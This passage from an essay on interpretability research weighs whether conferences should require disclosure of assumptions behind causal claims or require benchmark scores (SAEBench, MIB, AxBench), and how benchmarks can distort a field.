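One objection is that many current methods are too flawed to build standards around. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests that future methods could also use, which need not be theorems about existing methods. Lan and colleagues think that free exploration was right for a young field, but that researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards. They still don't want anyone to trust an auditing system until people have tested it in practice.

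The history of SAEBench supports their caution. If conferences had required good scores on the two measures that Chanin's audit later discredited, they would have rewarded SAEs for the wrong reasons. The objection is strong against compulsory scores and pass marks but much weaker against disclosure, because authors can list their assumptions without knowing which test is best.

Standards might also discourage exploration. The disclosure rule mostly avoids this because it covers only causal claims, so a team that finds an interesting pattern can still describe it. But authors could also avoid the rule by dropping the word "cause" and leaving readers to infer causation. Lin and Liu would forbid wording that readers could take as either causal or non-causal, so reviewers would have to recognise it. In their audit, two people agreed on the type of claim in an abstract for 80% of papers (a Cohen's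 kappa of 0.56), so reviewers would often disagree about which papers the rule covers.

The full five-dimension framework is a greater threat to exploration because it requires repeated training runs and studies with people. According to Lan and colleagues, one of the field's strengths is that people can do the research with few resources. Expecting all five measurements would make more sense for a company that relies on an explanation for a safety decision than for a student writing a first paper.

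Authors might also respond to a disclosure rule by copying the same paragraphs from paper to paper. Lin and Liu propose giving reviewers guidance on telling real disclosures from empty ones, but that is a lot to expect of busy reviewers. Lin and Liu's requirement to test or stress at least one assumption is probably a better safeguard, because an experiment is harder to copy than a paragraph.

### Is practical success enough?

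Some researchers would skip definitions and develop whatever works. New methods can give practitioners useful results within months, whereas foundational work may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that firm principles would lead to larger and more lasting advances, but they don't have an example from interpretability to prove this prediction.

Practical success also needs a standard. In AuditBench, several tools seemed useful until researchers compared them with ordinary chat. Developers who only want a tool that finds hidden behaviours don't need a definition of explanation, but they do need a fair baseline and a test on models they didn't choose. Lin and Liu's rule doesn't apply to such work as long as the developers claim only that the tool works.

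The history of deep learning seems to support the people who want to wait. Researchers found successful architectures and training methods long before anyone could explain why they worked, and definitions for interpretability might emerge the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the measurable accuracy of its predictions, and that interpretability has no such signal.

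Their answer is convincing, but it supports shared tests more than formal definitions. Deep learning advanced without much theory partly because researchers could all measure the same thing on the same data. If interpretability followed that example, it would adopt benchmarks such as MIB first and settle definitions later. This would be harder than it was for image classifiers, which could be checked against labelled photographs, because nobody knows the correct circuits or features for a large language model.

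### What if a benchmark becomes the target?

A shared benchmark can also distort the research it is supposed to measure. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied where they went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway.

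Two cases in the article show how strongly a benchmark can affect a field. In 1987 the first speech benchmark from DARPA, a US defence research agency, showed that the best AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. This contributed to a long decline in funding and interest. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet and helped start the deep learning boom.

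Interpretability had a smaller version of the 1987 result when Google DeepMind deprioritised SAE research after simple baselines beat SAEs. If AxBench and MAxBench became the field's main standard, researchers would also have less reason to work on finding concepts nobody thought to look for, because neither benchmark tests this. NAAIMES warn of the same effect in model evaluations, where automatic scoring can favour what a machine can easily score over what evaluators want to know.

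The lessons from model benchmarks only partly apply to interpretability. A classifier that scores higher on ImageNet has at least become better at labelling those photographs, but an interpretability method can raise its score without explaining anything better, for example by using a more flexible mapping to find MIB's variables. Optimising for a score is therefore riskier in interpretability, and a private test set, the usual protection against overfitting, wouldn't be enough. Benchmarks would also need controls such as random networks, and their organisers would have to withdraw measures that turn out to be faulty.

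On the other hand, researchers still face little pressure to chase benchmark scores. MIB is already a voluntary standard for circuits, but few teams compete on it, and no conference requires authors to report results on it.

This favours requiring disclosure before requiring benchmark scores. Conferences could require authors to list the assumptions behind their causal claims and report at least one control, but let them choose their benchmarks. A sensible first step would be a one-year trial on papers about circuits, after which the conference could check whether reviewers had questioned more of the papers' assumptions than in the year before. If most authors had copied the same paragraph, the organisers could drop the written list and keep only the required control.
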